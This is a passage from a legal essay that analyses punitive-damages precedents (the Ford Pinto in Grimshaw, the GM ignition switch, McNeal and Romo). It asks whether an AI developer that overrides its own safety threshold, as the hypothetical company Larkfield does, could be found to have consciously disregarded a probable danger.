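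Two of the engineers who knew about the defect had told Copp they were powerless to change the design. Ford argued that they were therefore not managers whose knowledge could count against the company. The court replied that the engineers had either raised the problem with management or kept quiet because they knew what management would say. In both cases, the people with real authority had made the decision. This reasoning would make it harder for an AI developer to avoid punitive damages by leaving a dangerous decision with staff who have no power to stop a release.

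Grimshaw's lawyers also relied on two internal reports. Ford's chassis designers wrote Exhibit 124 in September 1970, twelve days after the Pinto went on sale, to help the company respond to the proposed federal rule. They thought passing the fixed-barrier tests would probably require moving fuel tanks to a protected place such as above the axle. They noted that Ford had no plans to do this, and that the Pinto would have more difficulty complying than any other Ford line. The court thought it reasonable to infer that officials who set policy knew of the report.

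Exhibit 125 is a financial review that executives discussed at an April 1971 meeting chaired by MacDonald. Ford engineers estimated that a flak suit would cost $4 per car and that two suits or a bladder would cost $8. They recommended delaying these from 1974 until 1976 on all the affected models. The court gives the saving from this delay as $20.9 million in its main text but $10.9 million in a footnote quoting the report, and doesn't explain the difference. The court held that a jury could infer from the review that management knew it could make the Pinto safe for $4 to $8 and chose to wait in order to increase profits.

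The engineers' recommendation also has a more innocent reading. They reported that seven recent crash tests suggested moving the tank was probably unnecessary, and they hoped a stronger rear structure might be enough by itself. They recommended leaving room for the flak suits in case further tests showed that the cars needed them. An engineer could recommend this in good faith, to postpone an expense until it was known to be necessary. The jury was free to reject this reading, and on appeal the harsher one only had to be reasonable.

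The dates also limit what Exhibit 125 can prove. Ford built Gray's car in October 1971, and the recommendation concerned cars from 1974 onward. Even if the executives had rejected the recommendation, her Pinto would still have had no flak suit. The report is therefore better evidence of what they knew and how they thought about cost than of the decision to sell her car.

The opinion cites no memo in which an executive explained why Ford should sell the Pinto despite the tests. The plaintiffs had to piece together that decision from test results, sign-offs, two reports about regulation and Copp's account of the motive. In the hypothetical release, Larkfield's chief executive put all of this in two pages.

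### Possible harm and probable harm

Ford first argued that malice required an intention to hurt someone. The California Court of Appeal rejected this, relying on *Taylor* and earlier cases. It also reasoned that if a manufacturer only had to pay compensation, it might find it cheaper to keep paying than to fix the defect.

According to the court, Ford knew from the crash tests that its customers would be exposed to serious injury or death in a collision at 20 to 30 miles per hour, and there was evidence that it could have corrected the design cheaply but delayed doing so to protect its profits. The court concluded that this evidence was enough for a jury to find conscious disregard of the probability of injury. It also attributed the malice to the company, because the vice presidents had known of the test results and had the power to set policy.

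Ford had a better argument about the jury instructions. The trial judge had told jurors they could infer malice from conduct "done in conscious disregard of its possible results". Ford objected that this would condemn almost every design decision. A safer alternative is nearly always available, so engineers who choose a cheaper brake or a thinner door know that somebody might get hurt.

The court agreed with Ford that a judge should describe malice in terms of the probability of injury rather than the possibility, but it found that the wording had done no harm and upheld the award. The trial judge had also told the jurors that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car, or one that could never injure anyone, and words such as "wilful" made it clear that malice meant something much worse than an ordinary compromise. Grimshaw's lawyers had argued that injury was virtually certain and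 that management had learned this from the test results, and had never claimed that a mere possibility was enough.

This ruling protects companies that knowingly accept small risks, but it is less clear how to calculate the probability of harm. The court considered the danger to the consuming public as a whole, not to any one driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto crashes with fires between 1970 and mid-1977. It didn't determine how many of the victims would have survived without the fire. Ford had built more than two million Pintos by then, so the chance of a fatal fire in any given car was tiny, but the chance of at least one among all those cars was very high.

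Many ordinary features of any car that sells in the millions are also highly likely to hurt someone. That probability can't be enough for malice on its own, or Ford's objection would have been right. According to the court, the Pinto was different because its tank failed at such low speeds and Ford knew how to prevent this for a few dollars.

Ford also complained on appeal that the trial judge had not let it prove that its chief light-car engineer bought a Pinto for his own family when the model came out. The appeals court found no record that Ford had offered this evidence. It might have helped Ford, since an engineer who thought the car was likely to burn would presumably not have bought one for his family.

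### The cost-benefit memo

Many people who know about the Pinto have heard of a different document, an internal cost-benefit analysis. According to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), Ford delayed minor safety improvements for eight years because the analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, showed that making them sooner would not be profitable. The article came out while Grimshaw's lawsuit was under way, and business-ethics courses have repeated the story ever since.

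In 1973 two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, estimated that a change to fuel systems would cost $11 per vehicle, or $137.5 million for 12.5 million cars and light trucks. They estimated that it would prevent 180 burn deaths and 180 serious burn injuries a year, and valued the total benefit at about $49.5 million, so by their figures the change was not worth making.

But Grush and Saunby were studying fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Their figures covered vehicles from every manufacturer, and they calculated the benefit to society, not Ford's savings on legal bills. They wrote the analysis for NHTSA to support Ford's objections to a proposed rule, and based their value for a human life on the agency's figures. Overlawyered, a blog critical of American litigation, likewise summarizes Schwartz as finding that the "smoking gun" memo concerned American cars in general rather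 than Pintos. Gray's crash also happened the year before the memo, so Ford cannot have relied on it when designing or approving her car.

Accounts differ on whether the Grush-Saunby report influenced the verdict. On appeal, Ford complained that Grimshaw's lawyer had told jurors there was "plenty of documentation" for Ford's cost-benefit analyses, although the trial judge had excluded from evidence the famous example, the Grush-Saunby report. The California Court of Appeal did not dispute the exclusion, but answered that other documents showed Ford delaying safety features because of their cost, and that the judge had allowed Copp to testify that the company weighed life and limb against profits.

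The court may have added to the confusion by writing, in its central passage on malice, that Ford had engaged in a cost-benefit analysis "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". This statement rested mainly on Copp's testimony. The long passage of Exhibit 125 that the court reproduced lists costs and savings but does not estimate deaths or put a dollar value on them. Schwartz concluded that the Grush-Saunby report could not show that Ford traded lives for dollars when it designed the Pinto, but he added that Ford might have done so anyway.

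Grimshaw's jury punished Ford after hearing that its managers knew of a specific defect and saved money by not fixing it. The case is therefore weak evidence for the common belief that juries punish companies for writing down a cost-benefit analysis. Researchers have since tested that belief in experiments with mock jurors.

### The size of the award

The trial judge found the $125 million punitive award excessive and told Grimshaw to accept $3.5 million or face a new trial on punitive damages. Grimshaw accepted, then asked the Court of Appeal to restore more of the original award, and lost. In 2010, Horvitz & Levy corrected a newspaper that had reported that the appeals court ordered Ford to pay the full $125 million.

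The reduced award was about 1.4 times Grimshaw's compensation of $2,516,000. The court thought it modest for a company of Ford's size, but miscalculated the percentages. It put the award at roughly 0.005 percent of Ford's net worth and 0.03 percent of its 1976 income. Ford's net worth was $7.7 billion and its after-tax income was $983 million, so the correct figures are about 0.045 percent and 0.36 percent, which are still small. The jury's original award would have taken nearly 13 percent of a year's income.

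The $3.5 million award was also less than either savings figure in Exhibit 125, which suggests that one award of this size would not have changed the calculation. The comparison doesn't prove that the delay saved Ford money, because the savings covered many models besides the Pinto and Ford faced more than a hundred other lawsuits over rear-end Pinto crashes.

### Stubblefield and the Indiana prosecution

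In *Ford Motor Co. v. Stubblefield* (1984), the Georgia Court of Appeals also ruled against Ford, upholding $8 million in punitive damages over a fatal fire in another Ford model, the Mustang II. Internal memos recorded a decision to defer devices that would have protected the fuel tank, and the court accepted that a jury could punish Ford for putting profits first. The case is closer to a documented override than *Grimshaw* because the plaintiffs had a written record of the decision itself. But Georgia's test was conscious indifference to consequences, so the case is of limited use to a California plaintiff.

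A criminal jury in Indiana, by contrast, acquitted Ford in 1980. The case arose from a crash in August 1978, when a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind and the three teenage girls in it died. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, the first time an American company had faced a homicide charge over a defective product. The maximum fine was $30,000, but Ford spent about $1 million on its defense, against a prosecution budget of roughly $20,000. The jury deliberated for 25 hours, according to Gavin, a writer who once owned a Pinto. A commentary hosted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the prosecution should never have been brought.

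The acquittal does not contradict *Grimshaw*, because Indiana's prosecutors had to prove recklessness beyond a reasonable doubt and were prosecuting a different crash. The jurors also heard much more about other cars. A former head of NHTSA testified that the Pinto was about as safe as others in its class, and the defense showed films of a van doing similar damage to several competing models. In *Grimshaw*, the trial judge had excluded a Washington State accident study that Ford offered to show that Pintos were no more likely than other vehicles to injure people by fire. The appeals court upheld the exclusion because the study included few Pinto fires and its data were unreliable.

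Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure that the comparison with other cars decided the Indiana case. Still, the case suggests that a record of known danger may not be enough on its own to prove a case against a company. An AI developer that overrode its threshold would almost certainly try to show that its competitors had released equally dangerous models.

### Ford's tests and an AI developer's threshold

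The Pinto failed a fixed-barrier test that the federal government had proposed, not one that Ford had set for itself. The proposal would have applied only to cars built from January 1972, three months after Gray's. Ford had voluntarily decided to meet an easier test, in which a moving barrier hits the car at 20 miles per hour, but only from 1973. Its executives therefore didn't break any rule in force or any promise of their own when they approved her car. The closest thing to a threshold in the opinion is the court's statement that engineers in the industry were expected to redesign and retest a prototype that failed.

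This both helps and hurts a plaintiff who wants to use *Grimshaw* against an AI company. Ford could at least try to dismiss the proposed standard as a regulator's excessive caution, but a company can't say that about a threshold it wrote itself. However, the proposed standard mattered little to the court's reasoning on malice. It explained why Ford had run the tests, but what happened to the tank in those tests proved Ford's knowledge. A plaintiff with a signed override would need comparable proof, such as a test in which people easily got past the safeguard that the company went on to use.

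The other difference is the burden of proof. Ford asked the trial judge to tell the jurors that they needed clear and convincing evidence of malice. He refused, and the California Court of Appeal upheld his refusal. Section 3294 has required that level of proof since 1987, along with despicable conduct. The court described much of the evidence against Ford as circumstantial, and the account of management's motive came largely from Copp, a former executive who had left on bad terms. A jury today might well believe Copp. If it didn't, Exhibits 124 and 125 would probably not make malice highly probable, because they discuss the cost of complying with a rule and never describe the Pinto as too dangerous to sell.

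## The GM ignition switch: an approved breach of specification and years without a decision

Unlike Ford with the Pinto, General Motors (GM) broke its own standard when it put a faulty ignition switch into the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, two small cars aimed at young, first-time buyers. The switch turned too easily. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), Senator Dean Heller said that a knee against the key or a bump in the road could move it out of the Run position. The engine, power steering and power brakes then cut out, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

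GM sold the first of these cars in 2002 and recalled none of them over the switch until February 2014. The recall grew to 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the federal safety regulator's settlement with GM. By September 2015, GM had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from inflating. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017), however, links 124 deaths and 275 injuries to the switch.

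Much of the public evidence comes from an investigation that GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas, whose team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Valukas was not a neutral outsider, as he was one of three GM lawyers to whom federal prosecutors addressed their 2015 settlement agreement with the company. The agreement, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), includes a statement of facts that GM admitted were true.

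### The torque specification

By March 2001 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the Ion's switch, had settled its specifications. Among other things, they required at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque, or twisting force, to turn the key from Run to Accessory. That is roughly the torque a half-kilogram weight exerts when it hangs three centimeters from the center of the lock.

The switch never met the minimum torque specification. Delphi, the supplier, tested early versions in 2001 and 2002 and repeatedly scored them "Not OK". In January 2002, every set of samples fell below the specification, according to Fortune (2014). Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* adds that in February a Delphi engineer reported torque as low as 9.5 newton-centimeters, more than a third under the minimum. He also thought a fix could crack parts of the switch,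 wear it out early and impair its electrical functions.

DeGiorgio replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell". He didn't want to compromise its electrical performance or delay production, so he told Delphi to "maintain present course", although the mechanism that held the key in place was still too soft. The switch went into the Ion. In March 2002 he recommended it for the Cobalt too, and GM agreed.

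This case has the four parts of an override, since an engineer who could have held up the switch knew that it missed a limit in force and approved it anyway. But the limit was an engineering specification, not a safety threshold. According to Just Auto, it was one of about 60 specifications for the switch, and in 2014 a congressional aide still could not tell what missing one of them meant. DeGiorgio's quoted emails are about electrical performance and the production schedule, and don't mention crashes.

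A plaintiff seeking punitive damages for the 2002 decision would therefore have had to prove that DeGiorgio himself understood the danger. A few GM employees knew by 2001 that turning the key to Off or Accessory would disable the airbags, but the U.S. Department of Justice found that the engineers were not thinking about this effect.

It would also have been hard to attribute DeGiorgio's state of mind to GM. Valukas told the Senate that a single engineer had approved the switch and that the people investigating the Cobalt did not know this until 2013 (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). Under California's test in *White*, an engineer responsible for a car's switches probably doesn't determine corporate policy. A plaintiff could cite *Colucci* and argue that DeGiorgio had the power to set aside GM's specification, but waiving the limit on one part is a much narrower power than general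 discretion over company rules.

Others at GM had some warning. An internal report on the Ion in July 2001 noted the weak mechanism. GM later admitted that "certain GM engineers" had known before production that the switch was prone to slip, but it did not admit that any executive knew.

### A new switch with the old part number

In April 2006, after many complaints from other GM employees, DeGiorgio authorized a replacement switch with a longer plunger, which made the key harder to turn. He directed that the new switch keep the old part number, against GM's usual practice, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them.

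Accounts conflict on whether the redesigned switch met the specification. GM admitted to prosecutors that its tests in 2012 found that later cars met it. Delphi had told a House committee that the redesigned switch also failed to meet it, according to Gardner Business Media's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*.

The unrecorded change to the switch confused GM's investigators for years. Airbags were failing in older Cobalts but apparently not in newer ones, and GM's records showed no difference between their switches. An investigator asked DeGiorgio in early 2012 about changes that might explain the pattern, and he said there had been none that mattered. He said the same under oath in April 2013, when a plaintiff's lawyer showed him x-rays of two switches with plungers of different lengths. The next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference.

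Valukas concluded that keeping the old part number concealed the change, though GM documented the new switch internally and an engineer working on another problem mentioned it in a note in March 2007. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a few engineers in other departments received emails describing the changed part but apparently did not understand their significance. A plaintiff could argue that DeGiorgio would not have hidden the fix unless he knew the old switch was dangerous, but he might equally have wanted to hide that he had approved a bad part.

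### From the first complaints to the recall

GM opened its first engineering inquiry into the stalling in November 2004 and began five more over the next five years. In the first, GM considered a stronger switch and a different key, then closed the inquiry in March 2005 because neither made "an acceptable business case". According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), the engineers' presentation that month listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which changed the switch.

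In a second inquiry, engineers agreed to replace the slot in the head of the key with a small hole, so that a heavy key ring would pull on it with less leverage. The change would have cost less than a dollar a car, but they later dropped it.

These decisions look much like Ford's, but the people who made them understood the risk differently. They had classified the stalling as a non-safety problem. Valukas found that the engineers in 2004 and 2005 did not realize the airbags would fail, and that they debated cost because they did not recognize the problem as a safety defect. If he is right, these decisions are not good evidence of conscious disregard.

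A car that loses its power steering and brakes in traffic is dangerous even with working airbags. The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager argued this at the time and thought GM should fix the switch whatever it cost, but he lost the argument. In June 2005 two safety executives test-drove a Cobalt and found that a driver's knee could easily switch the car off. GM then told reporters that it did not consider this a safety concern.

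GM's dealings with the regulator are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. In February 2005 GM told dealers that the switch could cause stalls, but a formal bulletin later that year left out the word "stall". The manager responsible knew that customers would use that word, and he omitted it to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. The bulletin offered drivers an insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole, but only about 430 customers received one.

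In July 2005 a 16-year-old driver died in Maryland when the airbags in her Cobalt failed to inflate, and the car's recorder showed the ignition switch in the Accessory position. After a crash in Wisconsin killed two more teenagers in 2006, a police officer and researchers at Indiana University suggested, in separate reports completed by April 2007, that the switch had disabled the airbags. GM's own staff did not make that connection until years later.

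In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power-steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. The faulty ignition switch also caused a loss of power steering, among other failures, so GM could hardly defend its earlier classification of the switch problem, but nobody reopened it. Nine days after the recall, a 29-year-old woman died in Georgia when her Cobalt crashed with its switch in the Accessory position.

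By 2011 GM's lawyers had noticed that the airbag cases shared an ignition "anomaly" and pressed the company's safety investigators to look into it. In spring 2012 engineers visited a salvage yard, noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, and measured the force with scales for weighing fish, which came from a bait shop. An electrical engineer concluded that the switch was probably to blame and said so on May 15 at a meeting chaired by a vice president, who asked for more scientific confirmation. A second visit with better equipment provided it a week later.

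Federal rules required GM to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, but GM took about 20 months. Staff kept the matter outside the formal recall process while they worked out the remedy, the supply of parts and a full explanation for the regulator. During that time they twice assured NHTSA that GM handled defects promptly. The recall committee did not meet on the matter until December 2013, when it asked for further study. It approved a recall on January 31, 2014.

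Employees had names for the habits behind the delay. The "GM salute" meant crossing the arms and pointing at other people, according to the Valukas report as quoted by GM Authority (2014). The "GM nod" meant agreeing to a plan that nobody in the room intended to carry out. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas on the number of committees that had handled the switch and on how "impenetrable" he found the question of who, if anyone, had made the decisions. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages would face the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Morgan*.

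Accounts differ on how far up GM's management knowledge of the problem went. Valukas found that top executives, including chief executive Mary Barra, did not learn of it until December 2013, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) accused him of omitting material showing that GM's highest levels of management considered stalling a safety defect. By GM's own admissions, its safety director and its senior safety lawyer knew of the problem by 2012.

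### The words to avoid

GM also trained its engineers in how to write about defects. NHTSA attached slides from a January 2008 training session to its consent order. One slide lists words that engineers should keep out of reports and presentations. Some are lurid, such as "Hindenburg", "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque", but others are ordinary engineering terms, such as "defect", "dangerous", "failure", "problem" and "safety". The next slide gives replacements, including "issue, condition, matter" for "problem" and "does not perform to design" for "defect".

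Some of the advice was good. The trainers asked engineers to report measurements instead of opinions, and to make sure that someone dealt with every product risk they identified. "Visible crack 25mm long" is more useful than "failed". But in their slides the trainers also reproduced a passage from a DaimlerChrysler memo that plaintiffs had used at trial, and told engineers to imagine their words in a major newspaper. They listed "Dangerous... almost caused accident" among the comments that supposedly did not help to solve problems.

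NHTSA (2014) criticized GM for discouraging words that engineers need, and GM agreed to disavow the guidance. The slides came years after GM approved the switch and after the inquiries of 2004 and 2005, so they can't explain either. They would matter more in a trial about later conduct. A jury might infer that a company that teaches its staff not to write "defect" knows it has defects. GM could reply that, if staff were taught to avoid such words, their absence from its files proves nothing about what anyone believed.

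### The lawyers' warnings

Valukas told the Senate that by 2011 GM's outside lawyers had warned the company it might owe punitive damages for failing to deal with the problem for so many years. GM settled the case of a nursing student who had died in Tennessee, after an engineer explained to its legal staff why her airbags had failed.

In July 2013 the lawyers defending GM in the Georgia case urged it to settle that one too. They had little doubt that a jury would find the switch defective, unreasonably dangerous and below GM's own torque specification. They also said the plaintiffs' lawyer could argue compellingly that GM had known of the defect since the first 2005 Cobalts and "essentially has done nothing to correct the problem for the last nine years". GM settled for $5 million at the end of August.

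The lawyers treated the breached specification mainly as a reason the jury would find the switch defective. They relied on the closed inquiries and the long delay to show GM's knowledge. Because they were predicting what an opponent could argue, the letter is not an admission. It is good evidence that GM's in-house lawyers understood the accusation by July 2013, but weak evidence of what anyone believed in 2002 or 2005.

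Plaintiffs rarely see letters like this, because communications between a company and its lawyers are normally privileged. Prosecutors credited GM with volunteering some privileged material during their investigation.

### What the courts decided

GM's bankruptcy kept the 2002 approval largely out of the punitive damages litigation. In July 2009 a new company, usually called New GM, bought most of Old GM's assets and agreed to cover claims from later accidents in cars Old GM had built. The bankruptcy judge, Robert Gerber, ruled in November 2015 that plaintiffs could seek punitive damages from New GM based only on its own knowledge or conduct. That could include knowledge employees had brought from Old GM, as Above the Law (2015) explains. GM replied that no plaintiff had yet established such a claim, according to ABI.

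In *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit confirmed that New GM had not taken on Old GM's liability for punitive damages. Judge Dennis Jacobs based this on the sale contract, in which New GM assumed liabilities "for" death and injury that arose directly out of accidents. He reasoned that punitive damages are not paid "for" an injury, since their purpose is to punish. The court also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that New GM was liable simply as Old GM's successor. It was interpreting a contract and a bankruptcy order, and did not decide whether anyone at GM had acted with malice.

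Plaintiffs could still try to punish New GM for its slowness after 2009. Hundreds of similar federal cases went to one judge, Jesse Furman in New York, who scheduled a few "bellwether" trials to help both sides estimate what the rest were worth. One early plaintiff was Stephanie Cockram, a Virginia driver who had crashed her 2006 Cobalt in 2011. In August 2016, Furman dismissed her claims for negligent failure to recall and constructive fraud but let her ask a jury for punitive damages on her remaining claims, according to Mealey's (2016). He did not rule on whether her allegations were true. Courthouse News reports that of the two cases scheduled before hers, GM had settled one and the plaintiff had dropped the other.

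GM won the first trial in a second group of bellwethers. Dennis Ward had rear-ended a car in Tucson and blamed the switch for cutting his car's power. In July 2017 the jury found that the switch had not caused the crash, that Old GM had not designed it negligently and that New GM had not failed to warn him, according to Law360's *GM Ignition Switch Didn't Cause Driver's Crash, Jury Finds* (2017).

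The criminal case ended without a trial. In September 2015 prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud, then agreed to defer the prosecution for three years if GM admitted the facts, accepted an independent monitor and forfeited $900 million. Both charges concerned the period from spring 2012 to February 2014, not the decision to approve the switch. The U.S. Department of Justice noted that Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect, which is why the charges were about deception. GM promised not to contradict the admitted facts in later lawsuits, but it did not concede that Old GM's knowledge counted as its own.

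GM paid in several other ways:

- In May 2014 it admitted to NHTSA that it had reported the defect late, and agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum. It also agreed to stop postponing recall decisions merely because it had not yet found the precise cause or a remedy.
- It set up a compensation program with no overall limit. Victims could claim even if the bankruptcy would have blocked a lawsuit, but those who accepted an offer gave up the right to sue. The program had paid hundreds of millions of dollars by September 2015.
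- It agreed to settle personal injury lawsuits for $575 million, according to a lawyer cited in a story that Krisher (2015), of the Associated Press, links to.
- It settled with owners who said that they had overpaid for defective cars. They had claimed more than $77 billion and accepted less than 1 percent of that, after the judge ruled that they could not prove such losses. These figures come from Cornerstone Research's *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation*, and the firm worked for GM's lawyers.

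None of these rulings, verdicts or settlements includes a punitive award that a court upheld. The GM case is therefore evidence of litigation risk but not a precedent on conscious disregard. *Grimshaw* is such a precedent, though an old one. A company may settle because it fears punitive damages, expects to lose on compensation, or wants to end the publicity, and the amount it pays doesn't show which reason mattered most.

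### The switch and the Pinto compared

| | Ford Pinto | GM ignition switch |
|---|---|---|
| Whose standard was broken | The federal government's, which was only a proposal | GM's own torque specification |
| Who knew | Vice presidents, who received the crash-test results | In 2002, the switch engineer and some colleagues knew of the low torque. By spring 2012, the safety director and others knew that it could disable airbags |
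| Who decided | Two vice presidents and Lee Iacocca approved the car | One engineer approved the switch, and committees later declined to fix it |
| What was written | Test results, sign-offs and two reports about a proposed rule | Failed tests, emails, closed inquiries, dealer bulletins and a letter from counsel |

GM's breach is much easier to prove than anything Ford did wrong, because the switch missed a numerical specification and the engineer responsible wrote that production should go ahead. But a plaintiff who had to establish malice would probably prefer Ford's records, because Ford's tests showed fuel tanks bursting at low speed and the results reached people who ran the company. GM's torque reading of 9.5 showed only that the key turned too easily, and most of the engineers at GM apparently did not work out that a driver may lose the airbags as a result.

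The strongest evidence against GM concerns its handling of the recall, ten years after it approved the switch. By late May 2012 engineers had confirmed that the switch was below specification in most of the older cars they tested, and they knew that low torque could disable the airbags. A vice president had heard the theory at a meeting that the safety director and the safety lawyer also attended. A plaintiff injured after that date could argue that GM knew of a probable danger and deliberately left the cars on the road. GM's best answer would be that its staff were preparing a recall, however slowly, and had not decided against one. Its records contain many decisions to wait for more study but none to accept the risk.

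## Whether proceeding past a self-set threshold proves conscious disregard

At GM, one engineer waived a specification in 2002 and other people worked out the danger about ten years later. When an AI developer overrides a safety threshold, the executives who sign may know about both the breach and the danger on the same day. A plaintiff would probably argue:

1. The company's threshold records what it thought was dangerous.
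2. The company knew that its model had reached the threshold.
3. It chose to go ahead without the safeguard that its framework required.
4. Therefore, it consciously disregarded a probable danger.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. *Taylor* requires awareness of "probable dangerous consequences", and people often break safety rules without expecting anyone to get hurt, as when a driver speeds on an empty road at dawn. The plaintiff has to prove that the people who approved the override thought harm was probable without the safeguard. The threshold can be evidence of that belief, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the company chose that threshold.

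### Precautionary thresholds

An elevator with a ten-person limit will normally carry fifteen people safely, because its designers allowed a margin. A building manager who lets an eleventh person in has broken the rule but doesn't expect the elevator to fall. AI developers can leave margins too. If Larkfield's engineers thought a filter only needed to withstand 50 hours of testing but set the threshold at 200 to be safe, a filter that testers defeated after 150 hours would miss the threshold but might still be good enough.

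In the California Court of Appeal case *McNeal v. Whittaker, Clark & Daniels, Inc* (2022), the talc supplier Whittaker avoided punitive damages even though it had apparently failed to follow its own policy of not selling talc with detectable asbestos. Willie McNeal developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after using Old Spice talcum powder, which contained Whittaker's talc, from 1958 to 1980. In 1972 a laboratory found 1 percent asbestos in one of Whittaker's Italian talcs. In 1973 another laboratory found thousands of asbestos fibers per milligram in a sample from North Carolina, the source of most of the talc Whittaker supplied for Old Spice. Whittaker had no record of ever rejecting a shipment. In 1976 it told the Food and Drug Administration that about 74 samples had all tested clean, and left out the positive results.

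The court reversed the jury's award of $3 million in punitive damages. Whittaker's executives knew that asbestos was unsafe "if there were enough of it", but the evidence did not show that they knew trace amounts in talc would probably hurt anyone. One of the first medical reports linking cosmetic talc to mesothelioma came out in 1994. The court asked what the executives believed would happen to customers. The policy was poor evidence of that because it was tied to what laboratories could detect, not to an amount that anyone considered harmful. The court laid down no general rule about internal policies.

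In *Romo v. Ford Motor Co* (2002), the California Court of Appeal held that a jury could infer conscious disregard from the existence of Ford's internal standards and the complete absence of testing before production. A 1978 Ford Bronco SUV had rolled over in 1993 with a family of six inside. The steel front of the roof collapsed, the fiberglass rear broke loose, and three of them died. Ford had determined that a roof should withstand twice the vehicle's weight without passengers or cargo, and that fiberglass or molded plastic should not enclose passengers unless a steel skeleton reinforced it. On the evidence the court accepted, Ford's policymakers disregarded both policies to get the Bronco to market.

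*Romo* is more useful to a plaintiff than *Siva* or *Grimshaw* in one respect, because its jury had to apply the stricter test California adopted in 1987, which required the conduct to be despicable. The court thought it obvious that knowingly selling a vehicle that tended to roll over and didn't adequately protect people wearing seat belts was despicable.

The two cases probably differ because their standards had different purposes. Ford's dealt with what happens to people when a truck rolls over, and nobody needed more research to know that a collapsing roof can kill. Whittaker's marked the limit of a laboratory method. An AI threshold is closer to Ford's roof standard if the company's framework describes it as the point where a model could help someone kill thousands of people, and closer to Whittaker's detection limit if it is the point where the company's tests can no longer rule out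 a capability.

A company's threshold may also be stricter than the law, but legal compliance is not a complete defense. Ford pointed out that no federal roof standard applied to the 1978 Bronco and that the Bronco's roof exceeded the standard later applied to light trucks. The California Court of Appeal replied that a jury could treat exceeding the later standard as a coincidence, since malice depends on what the company thought at the time. A developer that breaks its own rule while obeying every statute is therefore in much the same position as one with no statute to obey, and the plaintiff still has to prove what the developer knew.

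### What a capability threshold measures

Most AI thresholds concern what a model can do, not how likely someone is to use it to cause harm. European law treats the two separately. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk mainly because of their intended uses, such as evaluating job candidates. The Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, which it presumes are high enough if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can know that its model exceeds that threshold without knowing how likely an accident is.

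Before Larkfield's model could injure a patient, a criminal had to try to use it, get past the filter, break into a hospital's network and do enough damage to delay treatment. Suppose the chief executive thought there was a one in five chance of a serious attempt during the six-week wait for the new filter, a nine in ten chance that an attacker would get past the old one, and a one in ten chance that an attacker who did so would injure someone. She would then estimate the overall risk at 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 1.8 percent, even though she was certain that the model had reached the threshold.

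Ford's crash tests had the same limitation, since they did not measure how often Pintos were hit from behind. But Ford did not need a study to know that rear-end collisions are common. Similarly, there was evidence in *Romo* that Ford knew utility vehicles with a high center of gravity were more likely to roll over than ordinary cars. Evidence that a danger arises regularly can therefore link a product's test results to what will probably happen to its users.

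A plaintiff may be able to find this evidence for hacking. Criminals already attack hospitals, and the developer's own logs may show people trying to get around its filter. Such evidence is harder to find for biological weapons because attacks with them have been so rare. A developer that released a model past its biological threshold would know that it had created a serious possibility of harm, but it would have much less basis for predicting that anyone would use the model to cause it.

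### Choosing not to test

A company can also deny that it knew its model had reached the threshold. This defense may succeed if the test result was ambiguous and the people who read it were honest. But skipping the test does not necessarily protect the company. When Ford launched the Bronco, it had no result showing that the roof failed its standards, because it had skipped tests it routinely ran on other vehicles. It discovered the failure when it tested the roof during a redesign, and it added steel reinforcement to the 1980 model. The California Court of Appeal thought a jury could treat the decision to skip the tests as evidence against Ford, because Ford's policymakers badly wanted the Bronco on sale and knew that the usual testing would delay it.

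Ford had plenty of warning before it skipped those tests. Its safety engineers had concluded that no utility vehicle should go into production without a roll bar, the original design for the 1978 Bronco included one, and a competitor had reinforced its removable fiberglass roof with metal. Executives who remove a roll bar and then skip the test have a fair idea of what the test would show. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it released a model without an evaluation after the previous version had come close to the threshold. Without such a warning, a missed test looks more like carelessness than conscious disregard.

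Ford argued that the family had to identify a particular person who had acted maliciously in 1978. The court disagreed, saying the family could instead show what information the company had and how its managers made decisions, as long as a jury could infer from this that the information had reached people who set policy. A former Ford executive testified that the truck division had chosen the roof, and that he was fairly confident it had never told top management about the risk. The court did not think this excused Ford, because executives in the division would have known of the safety engineers' findings and had the power to enforce them.

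The jury voted nine to three that Ford had acted with malice, the narrowest majority that California allows, and awarded $290 million in punitive damages. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that part of the case because of juror misconduct, but the appeals court reinstated the full award in 2002. In May 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the judgment and sent the case back for reconsideration under *State Farm v. Campbell*, its recent decision limiting the size of punitive awards. The California Court of Appeal then cut the award to $23,723,287, a little under five times the compensatory damages, in *Romo v. Ford Motor Co* (2003). *State Farm* did not undermine the finding of malice, but lawyers have to cite the 2002 opinion with care because the judgment it supported no longer stands.

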